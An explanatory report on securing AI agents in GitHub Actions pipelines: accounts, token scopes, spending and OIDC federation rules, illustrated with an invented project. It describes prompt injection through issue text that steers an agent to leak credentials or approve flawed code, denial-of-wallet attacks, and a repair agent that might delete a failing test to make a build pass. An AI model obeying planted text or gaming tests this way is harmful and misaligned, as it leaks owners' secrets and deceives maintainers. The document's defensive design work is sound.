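# Identity, permissions and spending limits for AI agents in build pipelines

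## What an AI agent in a build pipeline is, and what authority it holds

Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of software whenever its code changes, so that developers learn within minutes whether a change broke anything. The services that run these builds can also respond to other events, such as by labelling a new bug report. Traditionally, they follow a script that someone on the project wrote. Many projects now hand part of the work to an AI agent, a program built around a large language model. The agent reads text, chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a command line, and checks the result before choosing the next. Such agents sort bug reports, review proposed changes and repair failed builds, often with nobody watching.

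The use of AI agents in build pipelines has clearly spread well beyond a few early adopters. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September 2026 search of GitHub, the code-hosting service, returned roughly 30,300 CI configuration files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These are ready-made packages for running each company's agent inside CI. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for uses of about a thousand AI-related packages, which found 13,392 files in 10,792 repositories. Neither search shows how many agents are at work. A file can sit in a repository unused, and Wang and colleagues classified only 160 of the packages they searched for as able to act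 as agents (another 572 merely called a model).

### How a CI run works

Most of the published research concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A run starts when someone pushes code, opens a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) or files an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), or at a scheduled time. The event that starts a run is called its trigger. The project's repository contains one or more workflows, which are files that specify which events start which jobs, and with which permissions. GitHub defines a job as a set of steps that execute on the same machine, called a runner. Each step is either a shell script or an "action", a reusable package of code. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each job, though a project can also provide its own machines. The steps of a job share a machine, so each step can use files left on the disk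 by earlier ones.

The runner needs credentials to do anything beyond computing. GitHub always gives it a new job token, called GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of each job. The token works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own machines is after six hours at most. The permissions in the workflow determine whether the token's holder can only read the code or can also change it, label issues and publish releases.

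A job may also need secrets, which are stored passwords and keys for outside services, including the key through which calls to a language model are billed. An administrator saves each secret once, for a repository, an organisation or a single deployment environment. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow's author has explicitly included it. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the logs, but does not guarantee this because it can miss a value that appears in altered form.

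A run's trigger determines how much of this authority it receives. Someone with no rights in a repository can still send a fork pull request, which proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Under the ordinary pull-request trigger, GitHub gives the resulting run a read-only token and no secrets. By contrast, GitHub's *Compromised runners* lists new issues and issue comments among the triggers whose runs can hold secrets and a token with write permission. The difference is reasonable enough for fixed scripts, because a pull request contains code the runner will execute, while an issue contains only text, which a carefully written script handles only in the ways its author planned.

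### What changes when one step is an agent

An agent interprets the text of an issue, and that text affects which commands it runs next. Nobody can list those commands in advance, which is the reason for using an agent. GitHub recommends fixed workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for tasks that require interpretation, such as sorting issues or drafting a code improvement for a person to review. Its system for such tasks, GitHub Agentic Workflows, compiles a plain-English description of the task into an ordinary workflow with extra safeguards.

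Without such safeguards, the agent inherits whatever its job has, which Wang and colleagues list as workspace access, the token's permissions and any external credentials. GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a warning about intruders, shows how much access this can be. Anyone who can run commands on a runner can take the job token and every secret that the workflow refers to, and send them to a server elsewhere. The token's short life is little protection, because an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. An agent with a shell legitimately has the same access from the start, and it runs commands that no maintainer wrote or saw. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, traces the problem to the runner's single trust domain, where every part of a job can reach every other part. This suits fixed automation,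 but it also means that an agent that goes wrong can do damage well outside its own task.

### The example of acme/shop

Take an invented project, acme/shop, which keeps the code of an online shop in a public repository. It runs two agents.

The triage agent labels new issues. Its workflow starts whenever somebody opens an issue, which anybody with a GitHub account can do. The agent reads the title and description, decides whether the issue is a bug, a question or a request, and attaches the labels. It only needs to be able to change labels, and everything it reads comes from strangers. OpenAI had a workflow with almost the same design in the public repository for its Codex agent, and Wang and colleagues use a simplified version as their main example. One job inserts the issue's title and body into the agent's instructions and asks for suitable labels; a second job passes the reply to a script,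 which applies them. They point out that a stranger's text can do harm at both stages, by steering the agent and by shaping a reply that the script then treats as trusted input.

The repair agent has a harder task. Every night acme/shop builds and tests the latest version of its main branch. If the build fails, a second workflow starts the repair agent, which reads the build log and the source code, tries a correction, runs the tests again and opens a pull request for a maintainer to accept or refuse. On GitHub the natural trigger is the completion of another workflow, with a condition that lets the job run only after a failure. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* notes that a workflow started this way can access secrets and write tokens even if the earlier workflow could not. The repair agent reads mostly what acme's own developers wrote, but it needs a shell and the right to put code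 on a branch. It can also encounter comments and error messages from other people's packages, which a build usually downloads.

### Who it is, what it may do, what it may spend

Whoever sets up these agents must settle three kinds of authority: identity, permissions and spending. Identity is the account the agent acts under, which appears in the logs and which an administrator suspends when something goes wrong. Permissions cover what the agent can read, change and contact. Spending is the money it can use, and the model is usually billed separately. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the charge for model use goes to the account behind the key or other model credential, while GitHub charges for the runner's minutes (which are free for public repositories such as acme/shop). The limits are also set in different places. The workflow file sets the job token's permissions, whereas a budget for Claude,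 Codex or Gemini is set with the company that sells the model.

Setting an agent's identity, permissions or spending limit with care does not contain the agent if the other two are neglected. Suppose acme gives the triage agent its own account and stops there. The logs correctly show which agent relabelled four hundred issues or overwrote a release, and an administrator can shut it off without locking out a colleague. But the agent can still overwrite a release if its account can write to the code, and its spending on model calls is still uncapped.

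Suppose acme restricts the agent's permissions so that it can only attach labels. A stranger can still open a thousand issues overnight, each starting a run that the model provider charges for. An attack that targets the victim's bill is called denial of wallet, and Isbarov and colleagues tested it directly. Restricting the tools of agents that review pull requests stopped credential theft through the shell, but denial of wallet still worked, because the paid call to the model happens whether or not the agent has any tools. Restricting permissions also doesn't solve the problem of identity. If the triage agent shares its model key with three other acme projects, acme can't tell from the key which of the four ran up the bill, and cancelling the key stops all of them. GitHub suggests using a separate key for each repository to track these costs.

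A budget alone does no better. A cap of ten dollars a day would stop the flood of issues once spending reached ten dollars. But a single short run could do serious damage by posting a credential in a public comment, and it might cost acme only a few cents in model use, so no budget would stop it.

### How an agent comes to misuse its authority

An outsider can steer the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent will process so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Both attacks exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's issue as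 one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts carry authority. An issue that describes a broken checkout page can therefore also get the agent labelling it to do something else, simply by asking. The attacker doesn't need to know how to program. Wang and colleagues observe that a conventional script injection depends on text that the interpreter will accept as code, while prompt injection works with ordinary language.

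Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to produce something embarrassing or forbidden. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. But when the triage agent at acme/shop obeys a stranger, acme bears the loss rather than the vendor.

Better models help, but it is hard to say how much. Willison wrote in June 2025 that a model would very probably follow an instruction planted in a web page. Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of a pull request or an issue, yet at least one serious attack succeeded against every provider whose agent they tested. Willison objects to relying on resistance whatever the exact rate, because the same model can respond differently to the same text and attackers can rephrase without limit. By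 the standards of web security, a filter that catches 95 per cent of attempts is a failure because the attacker can try again.

He argues that data theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. His example is GitHub's own connector for linking agents to its service. That one tool let an agent read public issues that an attacker may have written, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed their contents. Vendors who fixed such vulnerabilities usually did so by blocking the agent's means of sending data out.

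If carelessly configured, acme's triage agent has all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The code is public, so the private data are the credentials, namely the job token and the model key. The untrusted content is the issue. Data can leave through a public comment or, if the agent has a shell, through any web request, since GitHub doesn't restrict network access for ordinary workflows by default. acme can't remove the untrusted content, because the agent's job is to read it, but it can keep the credentials out of the agent's reach or limit the ways data can leave. An agent whose only output is one of twelve labels can leak less than four bits of information per issue, so an attacker could steal a credential only very slowly. The repair agent needs more access and more tools, so acme gains most there by watching what outside text reaches it.

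Willison's combination is a test of whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data. Isbarov and colleagues overstate its scope when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks. In one of their own experiments, a planted instruction leads the agent to ignore a security flaw and give the code a clean report, without leaking any data. An agent with no secrets and no way to send data out can still mislabel, approve or overwrite whatever its permissions cover.

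An agent can also overstep its task without any outsider prompting it, as agents have done in practice. Told to get the nightly build passing, the repair agent might delete the failing test or loosen a release setting that stood in its way. Carefully selecting what it reads would not prevent this, since nobody planted anything. GitHub designs for this possibility, assuming in *Under the hood* that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and will abuse legitimate channels to take unwanted actions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that a compromised component may behave arbitrarily "within the privileges granted to them". acme can therefore work out the worst that either agent could do from the credentials, tools and budget it has given them, without having to guess whether an attacker or the agent itself would be the cause.

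## Choosing the account the agent acts as

An agent in a build pipeline usually needs two accounts, one on the code host and one with the company that sells the model.

The quickest option is for a developer to lend the agent their own code-host account. The developer creates a personal access token, a stored credential that acts with the authority of their account, and saves it as a secret for the workflow. A team can instead share a "bot" user, an ordinary user account whose password several people know. A third option is a GitHub App, a registered integration that an organisation installs on the repositories it chooses. The App has a built-in bot account and acts through installation tokens, which it requests as needed. The job token is also an installation token, because GitHub installs its own App on every repository that enables Actions. For access to the model, some model providers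 offer service accounts, which are non-human accounts with their own permissions, costs and log entries.

The table compares these options for an organisation such as acme. Copilot is GitHub's own AI service, and its use can be billed through a GitHub credential. Agents from other companies need an account with the model's provider.

| Credential | Reach | Lifetime | Name in the log | Who pays for the model | When the employee leaves |
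|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's personal access token | Classic: every repository the developer can reach. Fine-grained: chosen repositories of one owner | The developer decides; can be unlimited | The developer | With Copilot, the developer's seat | Stops working when the developer loses access |
| Shared bot user | Whatever the bot user can reach | The password lasts until someone changes it; tokens as above | The bot user | With Copilot, the bot user's seat | Keeps working, but the leaver may know the password |
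| GitHub App installation token | The repositories and permissions of the installation, or fewer | 1 hour | The App's bot | The owner of a separate model credential | Keeps working |
| Job token | The workflow's own repository | Until the job ends; at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 on the project's own | github-actions[bot] | With Copilot, the organisation; otherwise the owner of a separate model credential | Keeps working |
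| Service account at the model provider | The provider's services, within the account's roles; nothing on GitHub | Access tokens are short-lived; the account stays until someone removes it | The service account, in the provider's log | The organisation's account with the provider | Keeps working |

According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a fine-grained token can last for ever unless the organisation or enterprise has set a maximum lifetime. If a developer creates the token from a template link that gives no expiry, the default is 30 days or less. GitHub removes tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this won't remove the token of an agent that runs every night.

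The App's one-hour limit is also less strict than it looks, because a workflow needs the App's private key to request installation tokens, and acme would have to store that key as a secret. A thief who copied the key could keep requesting new tokens until somebody revoked the key. GitHub explains that each token also covers every repository and permission of the installation unless the requester asks for less. Anthropic's service accounts need no stored key, although Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) does not specify how long their access tokens last.

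### What a person's token lets an agent reach

A GitHub personal access token lets an agent do whatever the token's owner can do, within the permissions the owner selected. On a classic token, the older of the two kinds, those permissions (called scopes) limit the types of action but not the repositories, so the token works in every repository the owner can access in any organisation, and in the owner's personal repositories.

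Suppose the developer who set up acme's triage agent also works on acme's private payments code, and gave the agent a classic token whose scope includes private repositories. A stranger could then use an issue in acme/shop to make the agent read the payments code. The agent has that access only because the developer does, and nothing in the triage workflow mentions payments.

GitHub recommends its newer, fine-grained tokens instead. A developer can limit one to the issues of acme/shop, though every such token can also read public repositories. The objection about reach therefore applies mainly to classic tokens. These remain in use partly because there are things fine-grained tokens can't yet do, such as work across several organisations at once or contribute to a public project where the token's owner isn't a member. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your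 organization*, organisations on self-hosted GitHub servers accept both kinds by default.

A leak at Pearson, a British education publisher, suggests how much damage one personal token can do. TechRadar's *Textbook and testing giant Pearson hit by cyberattack, customer data leaked* reports that attackers entered the company's development environment in January 2025 using a GitLab token exposed in a publicly readable Git configuration file. GitLab is a code-hosting service, and the token gave them access to source code, which contained further credentials. According to The Express Tribune's *Pearson hit by cyberattack*, these were for Amazon's and Google's cloud services and for Salesforce, which companies use to manage customer records.

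Pearson confirmed the attack and the theft, and described the stolen material as mostly "legacy data". The details about the token are less certain because they come from unnamed sources in the BleepingComputer article *Education giant Pearson hit by cyberattack exposing customer data* (2025). The reported attack didn't involve an AI agent, but anyone who stole a token from an agent's job could follow the same steps. A token with access to only one repository would have exposed only the credentials in that repository.

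### How a workload identity differs

A workload identity belongs to a running program. *Do Your CI/CD Pipelines Need Identities?* (Davé, 2025) ties it to the organisation, repository, branch, workflow and run. The CI system lists these facts in a signed statement, which the receiving service checks before issuing a short-lived credential for that job. By contrast, anyone who holds a personal token can use it, and the token doesn't show whether a request came from the developer, the developer's agent or a thief.

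Deleting a personal token stops every script that relies on it, whereas acme can revoke one workflow's identity and leave the rest running. Davé recommends practising this by revoking a single pipeline's identity and confirming that nothing else stops, which he thinks should take minutes.

Davé runs strategy and marketing at Aembit, which sells software for managing workload identities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His main example is the Pearson case, where he calls the token long-lived and broadly scoped but gives no source for either detail. His argument for separate identities doesn't depend on those details. It relies only on the fact that a shared credential, by definition, gives anyone who holds it access to everything the credential covers.

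Separate identities also keep automation running when employees change roles or leave. Until August 2026, companies that wanted to automate their GitHub billing had to use the personal token of an enterprise owner or billing manager. The automation broke when that person changed roles or left, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged when it opened the same data to GitHub Apps. A shared bot user avoids the interruption, but somebody has to manage its password and change it whenever a colleague leaves. It also takes up a paid seat on GitHub's enterprise plan. An App's bot takes no seat and, as GitHub points out, has no password, so nobody can sign in as it.

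### What changed in June 2026

GitHub used to require anyone who ran Copilot in GitHub Agentic Workflows to create and store a personal access token, because model use couldn't be billed through the job token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* describes the change that removed this requirement on 11 June 2026. To use the job token instead, an organisation must enable a policy that lets Copilot's command-line agent run at the organisation's expense, and the workflow's author must add a permission for Copilot requests and recompile the workflow. In July, GitHub (2026) extended the arrangement to ordinary workflows that call Copilot's command-line agent directly. GitHub now strongly recommends the job token for organisation-owned repositories with a Copilot plan.

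The change affects whose name is on the bill. When a workflow uses a personal token, Copilot treats each request as coming from the person who created the token. It draws on that person's allowance, and their licence determines which models the agent can use. A request made with the job token comes from an installation, and GitHub associates no individual user with it. The organisation pays. (In a repository that belongs to a person rather than an organisation, the owner's Copilot seat pays.)

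This makes the cost records more accurate. Under the old arrangement, a developer who had once stored a token could appear responsible for the cost of hundreds of issues that other people had opened. But the new arrangement doesn't attribute costs to the people who caused them, and budgets for individual users no longer limit the spending. acme would have to look at the runs to find out which issues or builds cost the most.

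The June change covers only payment for Copilot. GitHub says a workflow that reads other repositories still needs a personal token. The change also didn't affect who appears as the author of an agent's pull requests, because Agentic Workflows already used the job token by default to open them.

### Which credentials can start further workflows

When an agent attaches a label or pushes a commit, the resulting event could start another workflow. GitHub suppresses most of these events if the agent used the job token, so that a workflow can't keep restarting itself. If the agent used a personal token or an App's installation token, the events start workflows as usual.

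GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* illustrates the difference with a job that, like acme's triage agent, adds a label to each new issue. Every workflow that responds to new labels will start if the job uses a personal token, but none will start if it uses the job token.

For the triage agent, this suppression is a real safeguard. Suppose acme later adds a workflow that hands every issue labelled "bug" to an agent that writes code. If the triage agent uses a personal token, a stranger who can influence its choice of label can start the second agent, which has far more authority. If it uses the job token, the label alone starts nothing. (The job token can still start a workflow through GitHub's two dispatch events, which exist for starting workflows deliberately, but an agent that can only attach labels has no way to use them.)

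If a workflow used the job token to open a pull request, the project's tests previously did not run, and a maintainer might merge the change without noticing. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that this also changed on 11 June. The tests now wait until somebody with write access approves the run. GitHub requires approval because generated code might otherwise run automatically in workflows that have access to sensitive information. The new rule covers pull requests that a workflow opens, reopens or updates with new commits. Adding a label to a pull request with the job token still does not start a workflow run.

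GitHub's FAQ for Agentic Workflows still describes the old behaviour and recommends working around it by storing a personal token with write access to the code. The newer documentation contradicts the FAQ. A project now needs another credential only if it wants the tests to start without approval.

An App token would let tests run unattended, which would be convenient for acme's repair agent because it works at night. But code that no person has looked at would then run in acme's test workflows, with access to whatever those workflows can reach. If a failure in the workflow that tests the agent's pull request also starts the agent, the agent could get into a loop, with each failed repair leading to another and acme paying for every attempt. acme can prevent this loop with a branch filter, so that the agent starts only when the build of the main branch fails.

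### Who can approve the agent's work

Many teams require a second person to approve a change before it enters the main branch. The platform enforces this by comparing accounts, so the choice of account for the agent can unintentionally weaken the rule.

If the repair agent opens a pull request with a developer's personal token, the developer counts as the author, and a ban on approving one's own work applies to them. If the agent uses a bot account, the ban applies to the bot, so the developer who told the agent what to write can approve the change and in effect review their own work. But a personal token whose permissions cover pull requests also lets the agent approve other people's changes in the developer's name.

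GitHub dealt with a version of this problem before agents were common, when users could write a workflow that supplied the required approval for their own change. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) gave organisations a setting to stop such approvals from counting. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting so that it could also stop workflows from creating pull requests. Because the same setting now controls both, if acme lets the job token open pull requests, the setting no longer stops the token from approving them, and acme must prevent that in some other way. If acme doesn't let the token open pull requests, Agentic Workflows by default files an issue with a link to the agent's branch, and a maintainer can open the pull request by hand.

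### Should the agent act for a person or as itself?

When an agent has its own account, anyone who can ask the agent for something can use the agent's access. For example, a contractor who isn't allowed to read acme's confidential issues could get a summary of them from an agent that is allowed to.

GitLab addresses this with composite identity, introduced in January 2025 (GitLab, 2025). The agent has a service account, but its token also identifies the person who made the request. GitLab checks the permissions of both on every request and allows access only if both have it. In the example, the agent could not open the confidential issues while working for the contractor. Roles follow the same rule. According to GitLab's user documentation, *Composite identity*, the more restrictive role applies, so when a Maintainer calls on an agent with the lower Developer role, the agent has only a Developer's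 permissions.

This design also addresses the approval problem. GitLab's developer page *Composite Identity* requires the human to be the author of any merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) that the agent creates at their request. By default, GitLab prevents people from approving their own merge requests, but if the agent were the author, the person who asked for the change could approve it. For commits that the agent pushes directly, Git records the service account as author and the human as committer. Audit entries name the service account "on behalf of" the human. An administrator can therefore see both who asked for the work and what did it, which a personal token or an independent bot account alone would not show.

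GitHub Apps can also act for a user through a user access token, and GitHub then marks the action as done by the App on that user's behalf. But the job token, which GitHub now recommends for Copilot in workflows, doesn't represent any user.

GitLab's approach requires the agent's service account to be a member of every project where the agent works. GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* reports that features using composite identity fail when a group doesn't allow new members to be added to its projects. In one such case, the agent's session opened, did nothing and eventually failed without an explanation.

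According to GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, the company also had to choose between one service account for the whole service, with a memorable name such as @claude, and a separate account for each group of projects. A shared name would be easier to find and use, but a flaw in the shared identity could affect every user of GitLab.com, and anyone might claim a popular name. GitLab chose to create a separate account for each group.

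Even so, a group's account can accumulate a lot of access. The agent can reach any project that both it and the requester can reach, including projects where the requester has never used it. If a senior developer asks the agent to look at a stranger's issue, a prompt injection in that issue can exploit all this shared access. Composite identity limits the agent according to who started it, even when someone else wrote the text it reads. It therefore restricts a contractor who runs the agent, but not an outsider who gets a trusted colleague to run it.

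The audit trail also has gaps. GitLab records audit events for requests these agents make through its REST API, but not for requests through its other programming interface or for Git operations such as copying a whole repository. An investigator has to consult the job logs for those.

Composite identity also doesn't work when nobody made a request, because there is no human identity to combine with the agent's. In GitLab's original design, an agent without a linked human could access nothing. GitLab still uses composite identity for agents that a person invokes, but scheduled automations now run under a dedicated service account whose role is the only limit on what they can do.

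Work on standards is unlikely to settle which design acme should choose. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE on how programs identify themselves across different systems. Davé also cites guidance from NIST (the US standards institute) and other bodies in support of least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires), isolation and a reliable record of where software came from. Either design can satisfy those principles.

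The better choice depends on whether there is a requester whose rights make a sensible limit. When a developer asks an agent to write tests, the developer's rights are a good limit, and composite identity is worth its complications. It would not suit acme's triage agent, because the people who open issues are mostly strangers with no right to attach labels. An agent limited to what both it and the requester can do could not attach them either. Composite identity would not suit the nightly repair agent either, because that agent has no requester.

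### The accounts for acme/shop

Both of acme's agents should therefore act as themselves. On GitHub, the triage agent uses the job token, with write permission only for labels. It needs no access to other repositories, and its labels should not start other workflows, so the job token's limits suit it.

acme also uses the job token for the repair agent, though the choice is closer. An App would give the agent a recognisable name in the project's history, and its tests would start without a maintainer's approval. But acme would have to store a private key, and the agent's code would run before anyone had seen it. A maintainer has to read the pull request in the morning anyway, so approving the test run adds little more than a click and a wait. acme would have reason to switch to an App if the agent started repairing several repositories, or if the maintainers found the wait for test results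 too long.

The disadvantage is that both agents appear on GitHub as github-actions[bot], as does any other workflow in the repository that uses the job token. To find out which of them added a label or made a commit, acme must trace the change back to a run. It can stop either agent by disabling that agent's workflow.

If acme runs both agents on Claude, it can separate their model access by creating two service accounts with Anthropic, one for triage and one for repairs, each with its own roles and audit trail. If too many issues come in, acme can suspend the triage account while the repair agent continues working on the nightly build. With Copilot, acme could use the job token for the model too and would need no service accounts, but it would have to separate the two agents' costs run by run.

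## Replacing stored keys with credentials issued for each run

A job on GitHub must prove that it is authorized before it can use either of acme's service accounts at Anthropic. The usual proof is an API key, a stored password that works until somebody deletes it. Workload identity federation replaces the key with a short-lived credential, which the job obtains during each run by presenting a statement about the job signed by GitHub. Anthropic made federation generally available on 17 June 2026, including for its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI has a similar system.

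### The exchange, step by step

The signed statement is an OIDC token, which follows the OpenID Connect standard. A job can request one only if its workflow grants the permission `id-token: write`. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* says this permission gives no write access to anything else. GitHub then puts the address of its token service, and a password for that address, in the runner's environment. The job sends a request to that address and names the service that will receive the token, called the audience. GitHub returns a token that expires after roughly five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* (WIF stands for workload identity federation).

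The job passes this token to the model provider, which first verifies the signature using public keys downloaded from GitHub. The provider also confirms that GitHub is the issuer, that the audience is the expected one and that the token hasn't expired. The audience check matters because a job may request tokens for several services. Without it, any of those services could present its token to the model provider and pose as the job.

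The provider then compares the token's claims, which are the individual facts in it, with a federation rule that an administrator at acme wrote in advance. If the claims satisfy the rule, the provider returns an access token for the service account named in the rule, and the job uses this token to call the model. The job also has to send some identifiers, such as the service account's number, but these don't need protection. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* recommends storing them as ordinary variables, since they give no access by themselves.

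Cloud providers used this method first. Rijal, Nipper and Emek write in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* that GitHub began letting jobs obtain temporary credentials for Amazon's AWS and other clouds in 2021. GitHub signs all its customers' tokens as the same issuer, so a valid signature shows only that a token came from some job on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs found real AWS roles (sets of permissions that a program can take on) whose rules didn't check which repository the job belonged to, so an unauthorised workflow could assume them. Datadog blamed a lack of awareness and insecure online guides, and noted that the official instructions from GitHub and AWS were sound.

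### What each claim establishes

According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the OIDC standard requires five claims: the issuer, subject, audience, expiry time and time of issue. GitHub adds about two dozen of its own. The table shows the claims that matter most for acme's repair agent. The repository number is invented.

| Claim | Value for the repair agent | What it establishes |
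|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | GitHub's token service | The token came from a job on GitHub, belonging to any customer |
| `aud` (audience) | Anthropic's API | The job requested the token for use at Anthropic |
| `sub` (subject) | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | The repository, plus a branch, tag, environment or pull-request event |
| `repository_id` | 456789 | The repository's permanent number, which survives a change of name |
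| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The branch or tag that GitHub associates with the run |
| `workflow_ref` | `acme/shop/.github/workflows/repair.yml@refs/heads/main` | The workflow file and the branch it came from |
| `event_name` | `workflow_run` | The trigger, here the completion of another workflow |
| `actor` | A GitHub username | Whose account set off the run |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Which token this is, so that a service can refuse to accept it twice |

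Most rules check the subject claim, whose last part depends on the job. If the job uses an environment (a named deployment target with its own secrets and approval rules), the subject contains the environment's name and omits the branch. For an ordinary pull-request run, the last part is `pull_request`. Adding an environment to a working workflow therefore changes the subject, and the provider may then refuse the token.

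None of these claims describes what the agent has read, so a repair job gets the same token whether the build log contains an ordinary error message or a prompt injection.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic match a token to an account

At OpenAI, an administrator registers GitHub as an identity provider and then creates a service account mapping, a federation rule that lists claims and their required values, all of which must match. The job states which provider and service account it wants, and OpenAI issues an access token only if exactly one enabled mapping matches. If more than one matches, OpenAI refuses the exchange rather than combining their permissions. It also permits only one mapping for each pair of provider and service account, so an administrator can't add mappings to let more workflows use the same account.

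A value in an OpenAI mapping may end in an asterisk, a wildcard that matches any further text. The asterisk cannot appear elsewhere in the value or be the whole value. For more complicated rules, the administrator can derive a new attribute from the claims, for example by joining the repository and branch into one string, and require a particular value for it.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a rule that links a registered issuer to a service account. The rule can require a subject (exact or ending in a wildcard), an audience, and exact values for any other claims. It can also include a condition written in the same small expression language that OpenAI uses for derived attributes. Each job names a rule, and Anthropic checks only that one, so a looser rule can't admit the job by accident. But a job can still name the looser rule, so each rule has to be safe on its own.

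A rule can set the lifetime of Anthropic's access token to anywhere from 60 seconds to a day. The guided setup fills in 600 seconds, while a rule created through the programming interface without a stated lifetime gets 3,600. Anthropic also limits the access token to twice the time left on the OIDC token. A GitHub OIDC token lasts about five minutes, so a job on GitHub gets about ten minutes at most, even if the rule allows a day. OpenAI reports the lifetime with each token, and the example in its guide is an hour. OpenAI issues no refresh token for renewing access, so a job that needs more time must repeat the exchange with a valid OIDC token.

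A shorter lifetime doesn't reduce what the token can do. With the default scope, an Anthropic token has the same access as an API key for the workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). An OpenAI token has all the permissions of its service account unless the mapping narrows them. An administrator can restrict the mapping to model requests, for instance, which is probably all a triage agent needs.

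Codex has a separate arrangement, still in beta, that maps a job to a user or service account in a company's ChatGPT workspace. If a job's environment contains both an old API key and the settings for federation, Codex uses federation, while Anthropic's client libraries use the key. A team that sets up federation for Claude but forgets to remove the old key may assume that the change has worked, because its jobs will still succeed using that key. Anthropic recommends checking which credential the job uses, removing the key from every place that supplies it, and then deleting the key.

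### A rule for the repair agent

A rule that checks only for the subject `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` is too weak for acme's repair agent, because the triage agent has the same subject. Anthropic's example is similar but also checks the owner and audience. A new issue has no branch, so GitHub runs the triage workflow on the default branch. It does the same when a workflow starts because another has finished. A stranger who took control of the triage agent could request an OIDC token and exchange it for access to the repair account, even though the agents have separate service accounts.

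The rule therefore has to identify the workflow as well:

```
subject        repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main
audience       Anthropic's API
repository_id  456789
workflow_ref   acme/shop/.github/workflows/repair.yml@refs/heads/main
event_name     workflow_run
account        shop-repair
lifetime       600 seconds
```

OpenAI recommends `workflow_ref` over the `workflow` claim, which contains only a display name. Someone can change that name, and two files can share it. The same conditions would work in an OpenAI mapping.

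The next table shows how this rule handles tokens from several sources, compared with a rule that checks only the exact subject and one that uses the loose pattern `repo:acme/shop*`.

| Source of the token | Subject | Full rule | Exact subject only | `repo:acme/shop*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair workflow, main branch | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Triage workflow, new issue | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
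| Workflow on the feature branch fix-cart | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/fix-cart` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Pull request from a branch of acme/shop | `repo:acme/shop:pull_request` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Main branch of acme/shop-demo | `repo:acme/shop-demo:ref:refs/heads/main` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Main branch of acme-tools/shop, a stranger's repository | `repo:acme-tools/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

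The loose pattern has no colon after "shop", so it covers every acme repository whose name begins with "shop", including a demonstration project that nobody maintains carefully. Its wildcard also covers the rest of the subject, so it accepts every branch. Anyone who can push a branch to acme/shop could add a workflow there that requests a token, and use the repair account without any review of the change. Writing `repo:acme/shop:*` excludes the demonstration project but still accepts every branch. Shortening the pattern to `repo:acme*` would be worse, because it would also match an organisation called acme-tools, which any stranger can register.

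Pull requests from forks are less dangerous here than they appear. In *Add details on claim verification for protected branches*, Senthilkumar proposed a weaker cloud account for pull requests, and a reviewer objected that runs from forks get neither secrets nor an OIDC token to exchange.

acme can check all this before it trusts the rule. GitHub publishes an action that prints the claims a job would send. If Anthropic refuses an exchange, the job sees only a general message that authentication failed, but an administrator can usually find the reason in the Claude Console. The most common cause with GitHub is a subject in a different form from the one the rule expects.

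### The pull_request_target trigger

GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger responds to pull requests, including those from forks, and gives the run access to secrets. To make this safer, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's own repository, where an outsider can't edit it. The secrets are still at risk if that workflow fetches and runs the outsider's code. GitHub now blocks the trigger in public repositories by default, though some repositories with their own policies may still allow it.

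GitHub's reference says that a run started by "a pull request event" has `pull_request` in its subject and that other runs have the branch. It doesn't say which form applies to `pull_request_target`. If it is the branch form, the subject is identical to the one for trusted work on main.

Anthropic advises requiring the `ref` claim to be the main branch, so that pull-request runs don't match. This excludes ordinary pull requests, whose reference is a temporary merge of the two branches, but probably not `pull_request_target` runs. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that since 8 December 2025 these runs always use the default branch as their reference, so their `ref` claim should also contain the main branch.

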